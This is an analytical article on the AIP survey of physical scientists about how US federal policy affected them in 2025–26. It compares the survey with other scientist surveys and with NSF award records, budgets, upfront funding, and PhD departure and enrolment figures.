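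The list omitted some important subjects, including political interference in science, even though the White House was proposing in summer 2026 to give political appointees more control over grants. Respondents worried about this could tick "federal funding" or "public trust", neither of which quite fits, or write in an answer. Only 5% of respondents, about a hundred people, wrote one in, but people tend to choose from the options they are given, so the list may still have missed things they cared about. AIP has not published the write-in answers.

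### AIP's interest in the results

AIP and the societies that distributed the survey campaign for more government spending on physical science, and many of their members depend on that money. APS says that its members sent close to 15,000 emails to Congress in 2025, and that their efforts helped restore nearly $10 billion to the budgets of four science agencies.

AIP's research contributes to this work. Francis Slakey, chief external affairs officer of APS, said in an AIP article that AIP's studies in 2025 had "informed the work of APS". AIP's *2025 Annual Report* describes a new working group on government affairs and advocacy, which grew from 40 people to 75 by the end of the year and produced several joint campaigns. Months before the survey, Owens also committed AIP to finding ways to keep the US "welcoming" to foreign scientists. A finding that federal policy had done little damage would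 have been awkward for all of them.

An interest of this kind is more likely to influence which questions AIP's statisticians ask and which results they put first than to make them tamper with the answers, and there is no sign that they did. The question about work, for example, offered four kinds of harm and no benefits, although NSF had promised to favour AI and quantum research. A quantum physicist who won a new grant as a result could only tick "no impact" or skip the question. AIP did let people report that visa changes had helped their careers, but it published only the share who said the changes had hurt them.

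The presentation also emphasises lost funding. Owens put the 19% who lost funding among the survey's three highlights. His summary describes the 61% who reported no impact on their work only as "most respondents", and McKenzie also left out the figure. Readers have to open the full report to find it, at the top of the table.

### The case for the survey

That full report is the best reason to take the survey seriously. AIP printed every question and answer option, so outsiders can spot the missing benefits or the split visa items. It gave the number of respondents under each table and plainly stated the main weakness of its method. It also published results that don't help a campaign for more funding, including the 61% and the large majority who would still encourage young people to enter the field.

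The survey's breadth is also valuable. Within a few months, AIP asked the same questions of astronomers, medical physicists, crystallographers and physics teachers, who work for different kinds of employer and rely on different agencies. A society that surveyed only its own members could not tell whether their problems were specific to its field. AIP's data could help to show this if it publishes the results by field and the smaller groups are large enough to compare.

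Some of the findings also don't need to be generalised. About 415 members of scientific societies say they lost funding for planned work because of federal policy, which is a substantial number whatever share of the membership they represent. AIP could ask them which agency was involved, how much money they lost and what happened to the project. It invited comments on several of the policy questions, so it may already have some of this information.

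AIP could also correct for some of the imbalance among its respondents. When Pew Research Center surveyed members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, students replied less often than others, so Pew gave each student's answers more weight to match the membership records. AIP could do the same kind of weighting for students, retirees and members abroad. It could also reduce the influence of AAS, which has 7,376 members but counts for almost as much as a society with 50,864. Weighting would not correct for the fact that people who had lost grants were more willing to reply, because no membership list records who they are. AIP could start with the separate reports it plans for the participating societies.

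## Other surveys of scientists about funding and policy

Several groups have asked US scientists how federal policy since January 2025 has affected their work, and most found more harm than AIP did. AIP's results contrast most with those of SciOPS, a standing panel of academic scientists run by Arizona State University. In the SciOPS survey, 56% of respondents said their research funding had decreased, while 19% of AIP's respondents had lost funding for planned work.

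### University scientists

The SciOPS researchers drew a random sample from their panel and received answers from 280 scientists at 131 universities. Two of the researchers, Eric Welch and Timothy Johnson, describe the survey in a Conversation article that Techdirt reprinted as *US Researchers Say Trump's Attack On Science Has Resulted In Self-Censorship*. They list biology, chemistry, civil and environmental engineering, computer and information science, geography and public health among the fields surveyed, but not physics or astronomy. The list may not be complete, so a few physicists may have taken part, but the results are mainly about other sciences.

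SciOPS calls its survey nationally representative, a claim AIP does not make about its own. The random draw only partly supports that description, because scientists chose whether to join the panel and then whether to answer a questionnaire about politics and their work. The sample is also small. By the standard formula, the margin of error on the 56% is about six percentage points. That is far too little to explain the gap with AIP, but if the six fields were equally represented, the margin within each would be about 14 points.

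In the SciOPS survey, 70% of respondents said they had become less able to recruit international students or postdocs, while 74% of AIP's US respondents thought policy had harmed recruitment to the United States. The SciOPS figure is better evidence of actual harm because its respondents were describing their own laboratories.

SciOPS also asked about things that AIP did not. It found that 55% of respondents had edited keywords in their research proposals, and more than a third had abandoned plans to work on at least one topic. Other answers were more about intentions than events. For example, 47% of SciOPS respondents were exploring retirement, but only 2% of AIP's respondents had retired or taken a buyout early.

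Ithaka S+R, a non-profit that studies higher education, ran a much larger survey than SciOPS in autumn 2025, covering 4,003 researchers at US institutions in fields from medicine to fine art. *The Impact of State and Federal Policies on Academic Researchers* (Ruediger, McCracken and Barefield, 2026) reports that 40% had less research money available because of federal policy. The figure was 54.8% among natural scientists (almost the same as in SciOPS), 28.2% among mathematicians and 16.1% in business schools. The report does not give separate figures for physics.

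Only 8% of the same 4,003 people said that the government had cancelled one of their federal grants in 2025, while 24% said they had applied to, or considered applying to, a federal grant programme that no longer existed. The share of these researchers counted as harmed can therefore be 8%, 24% or 40%, depending on the definition of harm.

The Ithaka S+R survey has an advantage over AIP's because most of its questions dealt with ordinary matters such as collaboration and the support researchers need. A scientist who had just lost a grant therefore had less reason to answer it than to answer a survey about federal policy.

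### Ecologists and astrobiologists

The American Society of Naturalists wrote the survey most like AIP's in design, and The Wildlife Society and 13 other groups took part. Societies in ecology, evolution and marine science emailed it to their members between 8 June and 17 July 2025. In *A technical report on the impacts of federal policies* (2025), the American Society of Naturalists reported that 35,166 invitations went out, including duplicates for people in several societies. AIP did not report how many invitations it sent. After removing suspected bots, duplicates and mostly empty forms, the organisers had 1,392 usable responses, or about 4% of invitations.

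Of these respondents, 17% reported the cancellation of a grant they had already won, close to AIP's 19% for lost funding. But only 6% reported no negative impact, compared with the 61% of AIP's respondents who reported no impact on their employment or work. Much of this difference comes from the answers each survey offered. The ecologists could choose uncertainty about the future, which 85% did, and stress and anxiety, which 79% did. AIP's question listed only concrete losses, such as a grant or a job, so a scientist who was worried but had lost nothing would count as unaffected.

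The ecologists' survey also let people report benefits, which AIP's question about work did not. Only about 1–2% reported a positive effect on their field, institution, research, career or personal life. One respondent said federal employees had become quicker to deal with permits. AIP therefore probably missed few positive answers by not offering that option, although federal priorities favoured some physicists more than they did ecologists.

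As in the AIP survey, respondents reported more harm to their field than to their own work. About 83% said federal policy had done extreme or irreparable harm to their field, while about 20% reported no impact on their own research. The Wildlife Society acknowledges that badly affected members may have been more likely to respond, and that government employees and immigrants may have stayed silent for fear of retaliation.

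The survey also found that federal grants covered an average of 15% of salary for tenured faculty, but between 63% and 75% for graduate students and postdocs. Students made up only 5% of AIP's respondents, so AIP heard little from a group that may hold few grants but depends on other people's grants for much of its salary.

The organisers repeated the survey in June 2026, at about the same time as AIP's, and received almost 1,000 responses. In the American Society of Naturalists' *A technical report on the impacts of federal policies* (2026), members again described lost jobs, training opportunities and access to data. Congress had by then rejected most of the cuts requested for FY2026, but the disruption evidently continued.

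A small survey of astrobiologists, who study the possibility of life beyond Earth, shows how wording affects the result. In *The Early Career Astrobiology Workforce Under Strain*, Dzurilla, Rizzo and colleagues (2026) analysed 142 responses collected between November 2025 and February 2026, mostly from PhD students and other early-career researchers. When asked about delays to ROSES, NASA's annual call for research proposals, 43.2% said their careers had suffered. The figure rose to 68.6% when the question covered delayed or cancelled funding from any agency, and to 89.3% for effects on respondents' future careers.

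Dzurilla and colleagues put the first increase at 26.9 points, but they subtracted the 41.7% who were not affected by the ROSES delay. The correct difference is 25.4 points. Their survey was opt-in, so its percentages may be too high for astrobiologists in general. The differences between questions are more reliable because the same people answered all three.

### Why 19% and 56% can both be right

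The table puts the funding questions roughly in order, from the loss of a particular grant to any effect on a career.

| What respondents reported | Survey | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation of a federal grant in 2025 | Ruediger and colleagues, all fields | 8% |
| Cancellation of an awarded grant | American Society of Naturalists, 2025 | 17% |
| Lost funding for a planned activity | Owens and colleagues, the AIP survey | 19% |
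| Less research money because of federal policy | Ruediger and colleagues, all fields | 40% |
| Less research money because of federal policy | Ruediger and colleagues, natural science | 55% |
| Decreased research funding | SciOPS | 56% |
| Delayed or cancelled funding affecting a current career | Dzurilla and colleagues | 69% |

AIP asked whether people had lost funding for something they planned to do, while SciOPS asked whether their research funding had gone down. A chemist whose grant ended on schedule and who failed to win another has less money, but might not say she "lost" funding for a planned activity. The SciOPS figure also covers money from every source, and around a quarter of its respondents reported declines in state, local or university funding. Some scientists' funding falls in any year, and SciOPS gives no figure for an ordinary year to compare with the 56%.

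Everyone in the SciOPS sample was an academic scientist, whereas AIP's respondents included retirees, schoolteachers and hospital physicists. Of the 1,649 people who told AIP what kind of employer they had, 46% worked at a university or four-year college. These roughly 760 people made up a third of all the society members in the survey.

If two-thirds of the roughly 415 people who lost funding worked at universities or colleges, 36% of the 760 respondents there would have lost funding. If all of them did, the rate would be 55%, but that is an upper limit because some people at national laboratories and companies must have lost funding too. The makeup of the sample could still account for a large part of the gap with SciOPS, even before considering differences in wording.

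Survey responses also vary by field. Biology and public health depend heavily on NIH, and geographers often study climate change, which NSF singled out for review in 2025. In the Ithaka S+R survey, natural scientists were almost twice as likely as mathematicians to report having less money.

The later date of AIP's survey could have raised or lowered the share of respondents reporting an impact. AIP asked in summer 2026 about everything since January 2025, so its respondents had more time to lose a grant than Ithaka S+R's did by autumn 2025. But courts had restored hundreds of grants by the time AIP asked, and researchers who got their money back may have answered "no impact".

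The two figures are therefore compatible, though both could still be too high if affected scientists were more likely to reply. AIP's question measures something between having less money to work with and having a grant taken away. Ithaka S+R's 55% is a better guide than AIP's 19% to the share of university scientists who have less money to work with, and its 8% is a better guide to the share who had a grant taken away, although the 8% covers all academic fields.

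Expecting a cut has effects that none of these questions fully measures. One ecologist wrote that their department had taken on only one graduate student that year, although it had lost no money. They explained that the threat had "essentially the same effect as actual funding cuts" because the department could not promise to pay students later.

### Physicists and physics students

In *Existential dread*, Sundstrom, Olivant and Brewe (2026) of Drexel University studied physicists in particular. They largely avoided the problem of low response by adding two questions to surveys that people were already filling in for other reasons. One was a survey of 56 associate professors with grants from the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation, of whom 55 responded. The others were compulsory registration forms for two APS conferences, one for graduate students and postdocs and one for undergraduates, both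 aimed at women and gender minorities.

More than half of each group said changes in science funding had a negative or very negative impact on their research. Professors were the most negative and undergraduates the least. Only five of the 254 people who answered chose "positive", and three of them then described harm, so those three may have misread the question.

Almost all of the professors replied, so self-selection can't explain their answers. But they were an unusual group of experimental physicists, each with up to $1.3 million in private funding. That money may have protected them from federal cuts, or, as successful applicants, they may have had more federal grants to lose. The comparison between career stages is also uncertain because the two groups answered at different times. The professors responded in July 2025, when the president was asking Congress to halve NSF's budget, and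 the undergraduates in January 2026, when NSF had a new budget with relatively small cuts.

The written answers describe how a cut affects people across a research group. One professor had had two awards suspended, each losing up to 18 months of funding. Another had stopped taking new students. Graduate students who had expected to do research full-time were teaching to make up the money, and undergraduates reported that paid summer research programmes had been cancelled. In AIP's survey, the professor with the suspended awards would certainly have counted among the 19%, but the students might not have known how to answer.

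Sundstrom and colleagues also summarise an AIP survey of physics and astronomy department heads. About half of the 115 who responded said their faculty were experiencing or expecting cuts in federal funding. A department head could answer yes because of one or two colleagues, so this doesn't mean that half of all faculty were affected.

*Advocacy for Physics and for Physicists* (Bennett, 2025) reports much weaker evidence from an informal survey of APS members. Bennett wrote it for a group of members who thought APS was responding too timidly to the administration, and who ran the survey themselves after failing to agree terms with its leaders. They posted the questionnaire on APS's online forums for subjects such as education, outreach and early-career science, and 101 people responded. Of the 64 who answered questions about their professional lives, 47%, or about 30 people, said that executive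 orders, funding cuts or layoffs had affected them.

Bennett says that the survey is not academic research and does not claim that it applies to every member, but still calls the results "likely representative" of members' general attitudes. That description is too strong, because the respondents were about 0.2% of APS and the forums excluded the divisions where physicists discuss their research fields. The survey is more useful for its questions about what members wanted, since AIP did not ask its respondents what help they needed. Three-quarters favoured a coalition of scientific societies, 69% wanted help finding secure career paths, and 47% said that emergency funds would help them.

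At a national congress held every three years or so, the Society of Physics Students, AIP's student organisation, asks undergraduates to choose the two most important issues facing students. *Undergraduate students grapple with an uncertain future* (Clardy, Conrad and Wright, 2026) reports the answers of 483 students in 2025 alongside those from three earlier congresses. The AIP survey has no such earlier results for comparison.

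| Issue | 2016 | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money for research | 22% | 17% | 9% | 31% |
| Careers in physics or astronomy | 15% | 15% | 16% | 34% |
| Politics and science | 2% | 9% | 5% | 15% |
| Mental health | 6% | 28% | 25% | 8% |
| Burnout | 5% | not offered | 41% | 20% |

Between 2022 and 2025, the share of students who chose research funding as a worry more than tripled, and the share who chose careers doubled. The share who chose burnout and mental health fell sharply, perhaps only because students had two choices and used them on newer worries. The students had also discussed their worries in small groups before filling in the form, which could have made their answers more alike. Neither the limit of two choices nor the group discussion is likely to explain such a large rise in concern about funding.

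This is the best evidence that people in physics became more worried about funding after 2025. It applies only to undergraduates who attend a national congress, but AIP's older respondents said they would encourage people like them to enter the field.

### Young researchers' plans to leave

In March 2025, two months into the new administration, Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026, *Before the Exodus?*) surveyed 916 PhD students and postdocs in biomedical laboratories. Of these, 72% said they were likely to stay in the US, while 93% said they would have given that answer six months earlier. The share likely to stay in academia fell from 66% to 44%, and the share satisfied or neutral about having done a PhD fell from 92% to 76%.

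The three economists had been studying how laboratories are managed when the policy changes began, and they used their contacts to measure the reaction. They wrote to more than 13,000 young researchers, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S* (2026). About 7% replied, from 770 laboratories at 134 institutions. Unhappy postdocs probably had more reason to reply.

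Another weakness is that respondents reported both their current feelings and their feelings six months earlier in the same questionnaire. People often misremember their own attitudes, and someone who is frightened about the future may recall last autumn as happier than it was. If only 85% had actually expected to stay in the US, for example, the fall would have been 13 points instead of 21. Asking the two questions side by side also hints to respondents that the researchers expect a change. But people sometimes assume that they have always felt as they do today, which would make the fall look too small.

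Azoulay and colleagues partly checked this. About a quarter of the respondents had already answered the question about their PhD in interviews before the end of 2024, and their recollections matched their earlier answers, with no sign of bias. This is good evidence that satisfaction fell, but the earlier interviews provided no check on the answers about plans to leave.

Published accounts disagree about which young scientists' plans to stay in the US changed most. Feder (2026), in *Young scientists in US reconsider their future*, reports that the share likely to stay fell by about 31 points among those with US undergraduate degrees and 16 points among those with undergraduate degrees from elsewhere. Agarwal, in *Study Shows Early-Career Scientists in the U.S. Are Rethinking Their Future*, writes that the decline was larger among foreign researchers, and largest among Europeans, followed by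 Indians and Latin Americans. Feder has therefore probably reversed the two figures.

Feder also notes that answers were similar whether or not a laboratory's funding was secure. If so, the mood changed more because of the general outlook than because of lost grants, and a question like AIP's would have missed that change.

The study covers only biomedical researchers, and it measures intentions, which people don't always carry out. Sadun acknowledged this to the Harvard Gazette. AIP's counts of new physics PhDs leaving the country are a better test for the physical sciences, and those counts have since risen.

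### AIP's collection of testimony

In September 2025, AIP also began collecting written accounts from people whose careers had suffered from changes in federal policy or funding. The project does not try to measure how common such harm is. *Physical Science Careers Disrupted* (Owens, 2025) sets out five open questions about people's roles, how the changes affected them and the possible consequences for science and society. AIP planned to keep the form open until at least August 2026 and to store the accounts in its Niels Bohr Library & Archives for historians.

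AIP invited only people with a disruption to report and let them write more than once, so the number of accounts cannot be used to estimate the share of scientists affected. The accounts are valuable for the details they can include, such as which agency stopped a grant, who lost a job as a result and whether the money came back. Contributors may remain anonymous or have AIP withhold their accounts for five years, so some accounts will not be available to historians until the early 2030s.

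## Records of grants, budgets and student numbers

NSF's public database of awards confirms that money for the physical sciences has become much harder to get, and unlike a survey, it doesn't depend on what scientists remember or which of them reply. *The shrinking NSF support for the physical sciences* (Duncombe, 2026), an article in Physics Today, reports that by early September 2026, with less than a month of the fiscal year left, MPS had made 31% fewer awards than its average for that date in 2000–24. AIP publishes Physics Today, but anyone can repeat the count using NSF's data.

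### NSF awards by field

MPS made its first grant in 1963 and was making more than 1,000 a year by the 1980s and more than 2,000 a year by the 2000s. Its grant total for FY2026 is the lowest since the 1980s, according to Zhang (2026), in *Astronomy, Materials Science Awards Plummet at NSF*. Compared with the average for 2021–24, astronomy awards fell by about half, materials research by more than 40%, and chemistry and mathematics by more than 30%. Physics awards fell by 13%, or by about 10% according to Duncombe's article.

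NSF declined to explain why physics did better, but it had promised to favour quantum information science, which may be part of the reason. The number of awards makes physics look healthier than it is. Marcel Agüeros, president of the American Astronomical Society, told Zhang that total physics funding had dropped further than the number of grants, so the average physics award must have shrunk.

*NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* (Quinn, 2026) reports that NSF had made 6,200 awards across all its fields by 17 September, compared with 8,600 by the same point in FY2025 and more than 10,000 in each of the four years before that. Scott Delaney, co-founder of Grant Witness, a group that tracks federal grants, told Quinn that NSF had effectively finished making awards for the year. The final total is therefore unlikely to be much above 6,200.

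NSF had a very bad year for awards, though not as bad as it looked in June. Grant Witness' *The NSF is on Track for its Worst Year in Generations* (2026) compared the pace then to 1973, when NSF made about 1,700 awards. NSF went on to make thousands of awards over the summer and finished closer to its level of the early 1980s.

A 50% fall in astronomy awards can be consistent with 19% of AIP's respondents losing funding, because the first figure measures the change in new grants and the second measures the share of respondents who lost money. Suppose 60 out of 100 astronomers hold three-year grants, and in a normal year 20 of those grants end and 20 new ones begin. If the agency halves its new awards for one year, 10 of the 100 astronomers go without a grant they would otherwise have had. Terminated grants and a second year of reduced awards would raise that share.

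AIP also ran its survey in the summer, before NSF had finished making awards. Astronomers still waiting for a decision in July could not yet report losing funding, so the survey probably missed some of the damage done in FY2026.

### Upfront funding

Congress gave NSF $8.75 billion for FY2026, about 3% less than the year before. AIP's *FY2026 National Science Foundation* (2026) notes that the FY2025 total includes the $234 million for construction that the administration refused to spend. Excluding that money from the FY2025 total, the appropriation fell by about 1%.

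Awards fell so much further partly because NSF changed how it pays for them. In the past, it often paid for a multi-year grant in yearly instalments from successive budgets. It now pays for most new grants in full at the start, which is called upfront funding.

A hypothetical programme has $30 million a year and makes three-year grants of $300,000 each. Under the old system, it pays $100,000 per grant per year and can start 100 grants annually. A third of its budget goes to new grants and the rest to grants from the previous two years. It then switches to paying new grants in full up front, while still owing instalments on the old ones.

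| Year | Owed on older grants | Left for new grants | New grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the switch | $20 million | $10 million | 100 |
| First year after | $20 million | $10 million | 33 |
| Second year after | $10 million | $20 million | 67 |
| Third year after | $0 | $30 million | 100 |

The programme spends $30 million every year but makes 100 fewer grants over the three years. The annual number of grants recovers, but the programme never makes up the missing 100. Less research is also under way in the second and third years, with 200 active grants instead of 300, because universities are holding money for work they haven't done yet.

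The programme could also pay off its older grants immediately. It would then owe $30 million in the first year, make no new grants, and return to 100 new grants the year after. NSF has also paid off the remaining instalments on some earlier awards in a lump sum. The effect on NSF's total is smaller than in the example because NSF already paid many grants in full before 2025.

NSF committed about $110,000 for each new graduate fellowship in 2022–24, according to Grant Witness (2026). In 2025 this rose to $258,000, and the number of new fellows fell from over 2,000 to 1,500 even though NSF's total commitment to them rose to $387 million. The money universities drew stayed at roughly $215 million to $229 million a year, since students still collect their stipends monthly.

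NSF awarded nearly 2,600 graduate research fellowships in 2026, so upfront funding does not have to keep the number of awards down for long. But the agency plans only about 1,500 for 2027 (Zhang, 2026, *NSF Graduate Research Fellowships Expected to Fall Next Year*).

Upfront funding does help people who win a grant, because their later instalments no longer depend on the next budget. That protection is useful while the president keeps asking Congress to halve NSF's budget. The switch hurts those who apply while it is under way, and young researchers without an existing grant are probably hit hardest.

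### The billion dollars held back

In FY2025, NSF spent roughly as much as before on fewer grants, which upfront funding alone could explain. That was no longer true in FY2026, so upfront funding can't be the whole explanation.

| Fiscal year | New awards | Total committed |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 11,000 | about $8.2 billion |
| 2025 | about 8,800 | $8.17 billion |
| 2026, to 17 September | 6,200 | $6.3 billion |

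The figures for the first two years come from an analysis by the magazine Science, which Briefly's *Science: Total NSF, NIH Funding Didn't Plunge in Fiscal 2025* summarises, and those for 2026 come from Quinn. By mid-September 2026, NSF had committed $1.8 billion less than the $8.1 billion it had committed by the same point in 2025. Republicans on the House Science Committee said in June that NSF's total funding for the year was "very commensurate" with earlier years, but the amount committed by mid-September was 22% lower than a year earlier.

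NSF had set aside money equal to more than half of that gap. *NSF set to issue lowest number of new grants in four decades* (Garisto, 2026) revealed the set-aside in Nature on 20 August. According to *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少* (Wen Lele, 2026), a summary of Garisto's report for the newspaper China Science Daily, NSF put $1 billion into a central account that its core grant programmes could not use. An anonymous NSF employee said most of it was for Grand Research Challenges, a White House project covering fields such as advanced materials and AI. Neal Lane, a physicist who ran NSF under President Clinton, said it was unprecedented to hold back so much in a single year.

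NSF staff had noticed the missing money two months earlier. On 18 June, with three-quarters of the fiscal year over, the head of a unit within MPS told programme managers in a memo that their budget for the year was 30% below its FY2025 level of about $260 million. Science reported the memo in *NSF Slashes Research Programs to Support New Tech Initiative, Insiders Say*. Insiders suspected at the time that the money was going to X-Labs, a $1.5 billion programme for independent teams of researchers, engineers and entrepreneurs. They may have guessed the wrong programme, or NSF may have been saving for both, but it has not publicly explained the cut.

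Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, uses NSF's spending plan to give the best account of which parts of the agency lost money. Congress provided $7,176.5 million for NSF's main research account in both FY2024 and FY2026, but the six traditional research directorates, including MPS, together lost $860 million, or 16%. The directorate for technology and partnerships, which runs X-Labs, gained $283 million. Most of the rest went to cross-agency activities, administration and polar research.

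Widder's article is an opinion piece criticizing the technology directorate, but the comparison is fair, and it raises a constitutional question as well as a scientific one. In a report accompanying the FY2026 law, Congress told NSF that no directorate should fall more than 5% below its FY2024 level, but all six traditional directorates fell further than that. Lawmakers had rejected the president's cuts, and the agency carried out part of them anyway by moving money around.

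NSF has two years to spend its appropriation, so the billion dollars can still fund research in FY2027. Some physicists will be well placed to win it. A materials scientist working with AI might gain from Grand Research Challenges, but an astronomer who needs $400,000 to pay a postdoc probably won't.

### Staff losses, the shutdown and NSF's reply

Staff losses are a weaker explanation than the money. NSF has fewer people to run reviews, and Wen lists the staff cuts among the year's difficulties. But Scientific American's *Top U.S. science funder slows research grants to universities* reports that NSF's award office still took only ten days on average to finalise a grant, the last stage of the process. The article blames the slow year on a 43-day government shutdown in late 2025 and on the White House's delay in releasing NSF's budget. Both can explain a late start, but not why NSF told staff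 to submit their last award recommendations by 3 August, eight weeks before the year ended.

According to an internal list, the same award office had stalled 33 proposals from researchers at Duke, Harvard, Princeton and Yale or their collaborators. The White House denied acting against the four universities. Either way, 33 proposals are less than 1% of a shortfall of about 5,000 awards.

NSF responds that it is "focused on" longer and larger awards and is investing in basic research in line with the administration's priorities. This response has some merit, because a five-year grant costs more than a three-year one, so an agency that makes longer awards will make fewer of them. Some reformers would welcome the change, since researchers with longer grants spend less time applying for the next one.

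Larger awards can't explain a fall in total spending. If NSF had only replaced many small grants with fewer large ones, it would still have committed about $8 billion by September, as it had the year before. In physics, awards seem to have become smaller. NSF's spokesperson did not directly answer Nature's question about the withheld money.

In August NSF announced 12 funding opportunities worth over $1.5 billion for foundational research. Brian Stone, its acting head, promised to redouble the agency's commitment to such research in *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* (Stone, 2026). But Zhang found from the detailed calls for proposals that NSF expects to make at least 30% fewer awards in FY2027 in every MPS field except physics, where it expects to make 10% fewer. In the worked example, the number of new grants starts to recover in the second year. If upfront funding were the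 main cause, NSF should be planning for a recovery too.

### The Department of Energy, NASA and NIH

NSF awards are a good measure of conditions in university physics and astronomy departments, but a poor one for scientists who rely on DOE or NASA. So a 31% drop at MPS doesn't mean that physical scientists as a whole have lost 31% of their grants.

The threat to DOE has been milder. For FY2027 the president asked Congress to cut DOE's Office of Science by 13%, or about $1.1 billion, and NASA's science programmes by 47%, according to APS News' *Science Policy News from AIP* (2026). Judging by the budget request, a particle physicist at a DOE laboratory has been in a safer position than an astronomer who uses both NSF's and NASA's telescopes, who has had reason to worry about both sources of money.

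NIH committed its full budget in both FY2025 and FY2026, according to *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026), a report from the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC). But it made fewer awards each year, and applicants waited longer for them. Many universities learned only late in the year which grants they would get. The medical physicists in AIP's survey could have lost out at NIH even though its total spending never fell.

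### The FY2027 budget

*House Republicans Propose Cutting Science Budgets, but by Less than Trump* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that the president's request would cut NSF by 54%, to around $4 billion, and MPS by 67%. House Republicans proposed $7 billion for NSF, a 20% cut, in a bill that would reduce NSF's main research account by only 10%. They also proposed about $6 billion for NASA science, down from $7.3 billion but above the president's request of $3.9 billion, while keeping NASA's total budget level.

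Draft bills from the Senate's Republican-led appropriations committee, published on 12 November, would modestly increase funding for both NSF and NASA science, while the House bills would cut it by 20% and 17% respectively (McKenzie, 2026, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*). The request therefore has little support in either chamber, but the two chambers are still far apart, by at least $1.75 billion for NSF.

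Researchers could once assume that a level budget meant a roughly level number of grants. That stopped being true in FY2026, so a good appropriation would help less than it used to. Joshua Rosenbloom, an economist of science at Iowa State University, told Zhang that uncertainty makes the shortage harder to survive. A university may use its reserves to keep a laboratory going if it expects money to return next year, but it has much less reason to do so if it can't tell whether the cut is permanent.

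NSF's leadership is uncertain too. Its acting head is due to leave at the end of 2026, and the chair of the Senate committee handling Jim O'Neill's nomination as permanent director opposed him and cancelled the vote, according to AIP's *The Week of Nov 23, 2026* (2026). Democrats will control both chambers from January, so the next director may need votes from the party that has complained most about the missing grants.

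### The stopgap law and the grants rule

A continuing resolution has funded the government since 1 October and expires on 11 December 2026. It also blocks OMB's proposed rule giving political appointees more control over federal grants. The House passed the resolution on 1 September, a month before the fiscal year began (Zhang 2026, *Congress Delays OMB Grantmaking Rule with Stopgap Funding Bill*).

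In early December the block looked as though it might lapse. None of the funding bills then under consideration would have extended it, according to the campaign page *Urge Congress to Block the OMB Rule and Support Science*. On 8 December the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Appropriations Committee introduced a new continuing resolution that would extend both the funding and the block to 19 March 2027. *House Appropriators Introduce CR Through March 19, 2027* (Smith, 2026) reports that the Senate wanted a much larger package that included defence and farm legislation, and that the two chambers had not reached agreement that day.

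An extension would keep NSF funding at roughly its FY2026 level until March, but it would not stop agencies from adopting parts of the rule on their own. Ngun (2026) reports in *Protecting Research in the Final Stretch of 2026* that several agencies have already put political review, wider powers to end grants and limits on foreign collaboration into their own policies. Ngun works for the Stand Up for Science Foundation, which campaigns against the rule, but she credits NSF with scaling back some of its changes after complaints.

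### Money for AI

Some of the money leaving ordinary grant programmes is moving towards AI. Grand Research Challenges is the clearest example at NSF. The directorate for social and behavioural science, which the White House wants to close, had made 84 awards by August, about 11% of its usual number. Even there, most awards were in areas such as AI, cognitive neuroscience and decision-making, and none went to sociology, economics or archaeology.

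DOE has gone further with the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The programme is meant to speed up research by combining AI with the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data, and it now includes 278 projects. Many of the laboratories' scientists are physicists, chemists and materials researchers, so it offers physical scientists a new source of support. The number of projects doesn't show how much of the money is new and how much DOE took from existing research.

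NSF has made fewer grants to computer scientists even though funding for AI projects has grown. By July 2026 its computing directorate, which funds much of the basic research behind AI, had made 474 awards, 43% fewer than the average of 838 by that date in FY2021–24, according to the Association of American Universities (AAU). The drop was larger than the one at MPS. The administration seems to prefer large, directed programmes in AI to grants for research that individual scientists propose.

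This may have affected the answers to AIP's question about important issues. A physicist could have chosen AI because a Genesis project pays her salary, or because she thinks such projects are the reason her own proposal failed. In either case, her answer would be partly about federal funding.

### New PhDs leaving the country

AIP tracks what happens to each class of physics PhDs. Of the non-citizens who graduated in 2024–25, 29% left the US, up from 16% in the previous class. A class contains several hundred non-citizens, so chance alone would be very unlikely to produce an increase this large.

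This is stronger evidence than young scientists' stated intentions, because these people actually left. It also supports the view of most AIP respondents that federal policy was driving talent away. AIP had asked them about recruiting people to the US, whereas the departures concern keeping people who were already there. But departures may also affect recruitment, because a student choosing between Illinois and Munich will presumably want to know whether she could stay after her degree.

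The figures don't record why people left. Much of the class finished in the spring and summer of 2025, just after the student visa revocations and while NSF was terminating grants. Some graduates may have feared for their visas, and others may have found that the professor who would have hired them had no money. Both would be effects of federal policy, but they call for different remedies. A third group had better offers abroad, as some graduates do every year.

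A single year of data also can't establish a trend. Departures could fall if postdoctoral jobs recover, and some of those who left may return. If the next class leaves at a similar rate, 2025 will be much harder to treat as a temporary shock.

### PhD enrolment

AIP reports that physics PhD enrolment fell by 8% in autumn 2025. Its early analysis suggests a further drop of 13–18% in 2026, which would leave enrolment 20–25% below its 2024 level.

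The timing fits the record of grants. Departments make most of their offers between January and April, so they had only a few weeks to react to the new administration before choosing the students who started in 2025. By early 2026 they had seen a year of terminated grants and slow awards. A PhD student typically needs five or six years of support, so doubts about future grants are enough to reduce offers.

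Visa policy is the obvious alternative explanation for the fall in student numbers. If it were the main cause, the fall should be concentrated among students from abroad, whereas a shortage of money should also reduce the number of American students. Separate figures for the two groups, along with the number of applications and offers, would do much to show which explanation is right.

In either case, the decline contrasts with the survey's most cheerful result, that a large majority would encourage young people to enter the field. Encouragement does little for applicants if departments have fewer places. Agüeros made a similar point about NSF's ordinary research grants, which he said exist "primarily to pay junior researchers to work on projects". Fewer grants now mean fewer trained scientists in the 2030s, and a later budget increase can't quickly replace them.

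### Cancelled trips and unwritten proposals

Conference registrations could provide a similar check on AIP's finding about respondents abroad who changed or cancelled plans for US meetings. A useful test would compare registrations by country of residence at the same meeting over several years. Total attendance is much less informative because it varies with the host city, and APS's totals before and after 2025 are hard to compare because it merged its two largest annual meetings that year. Total attendance could also reach a record despite a fall in European attendance if enough local students came.

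Award records have a larger gap, because they contain only the research that an agency agreed to fund. NSF's database doesn't include a chemist who never writes a climate proposal because it seems hopeless, or a postdoc who leaves for industry before applying for a first grant. Surveys are the only way to find such people, as SciOPS did by asking about abandoned research topics.

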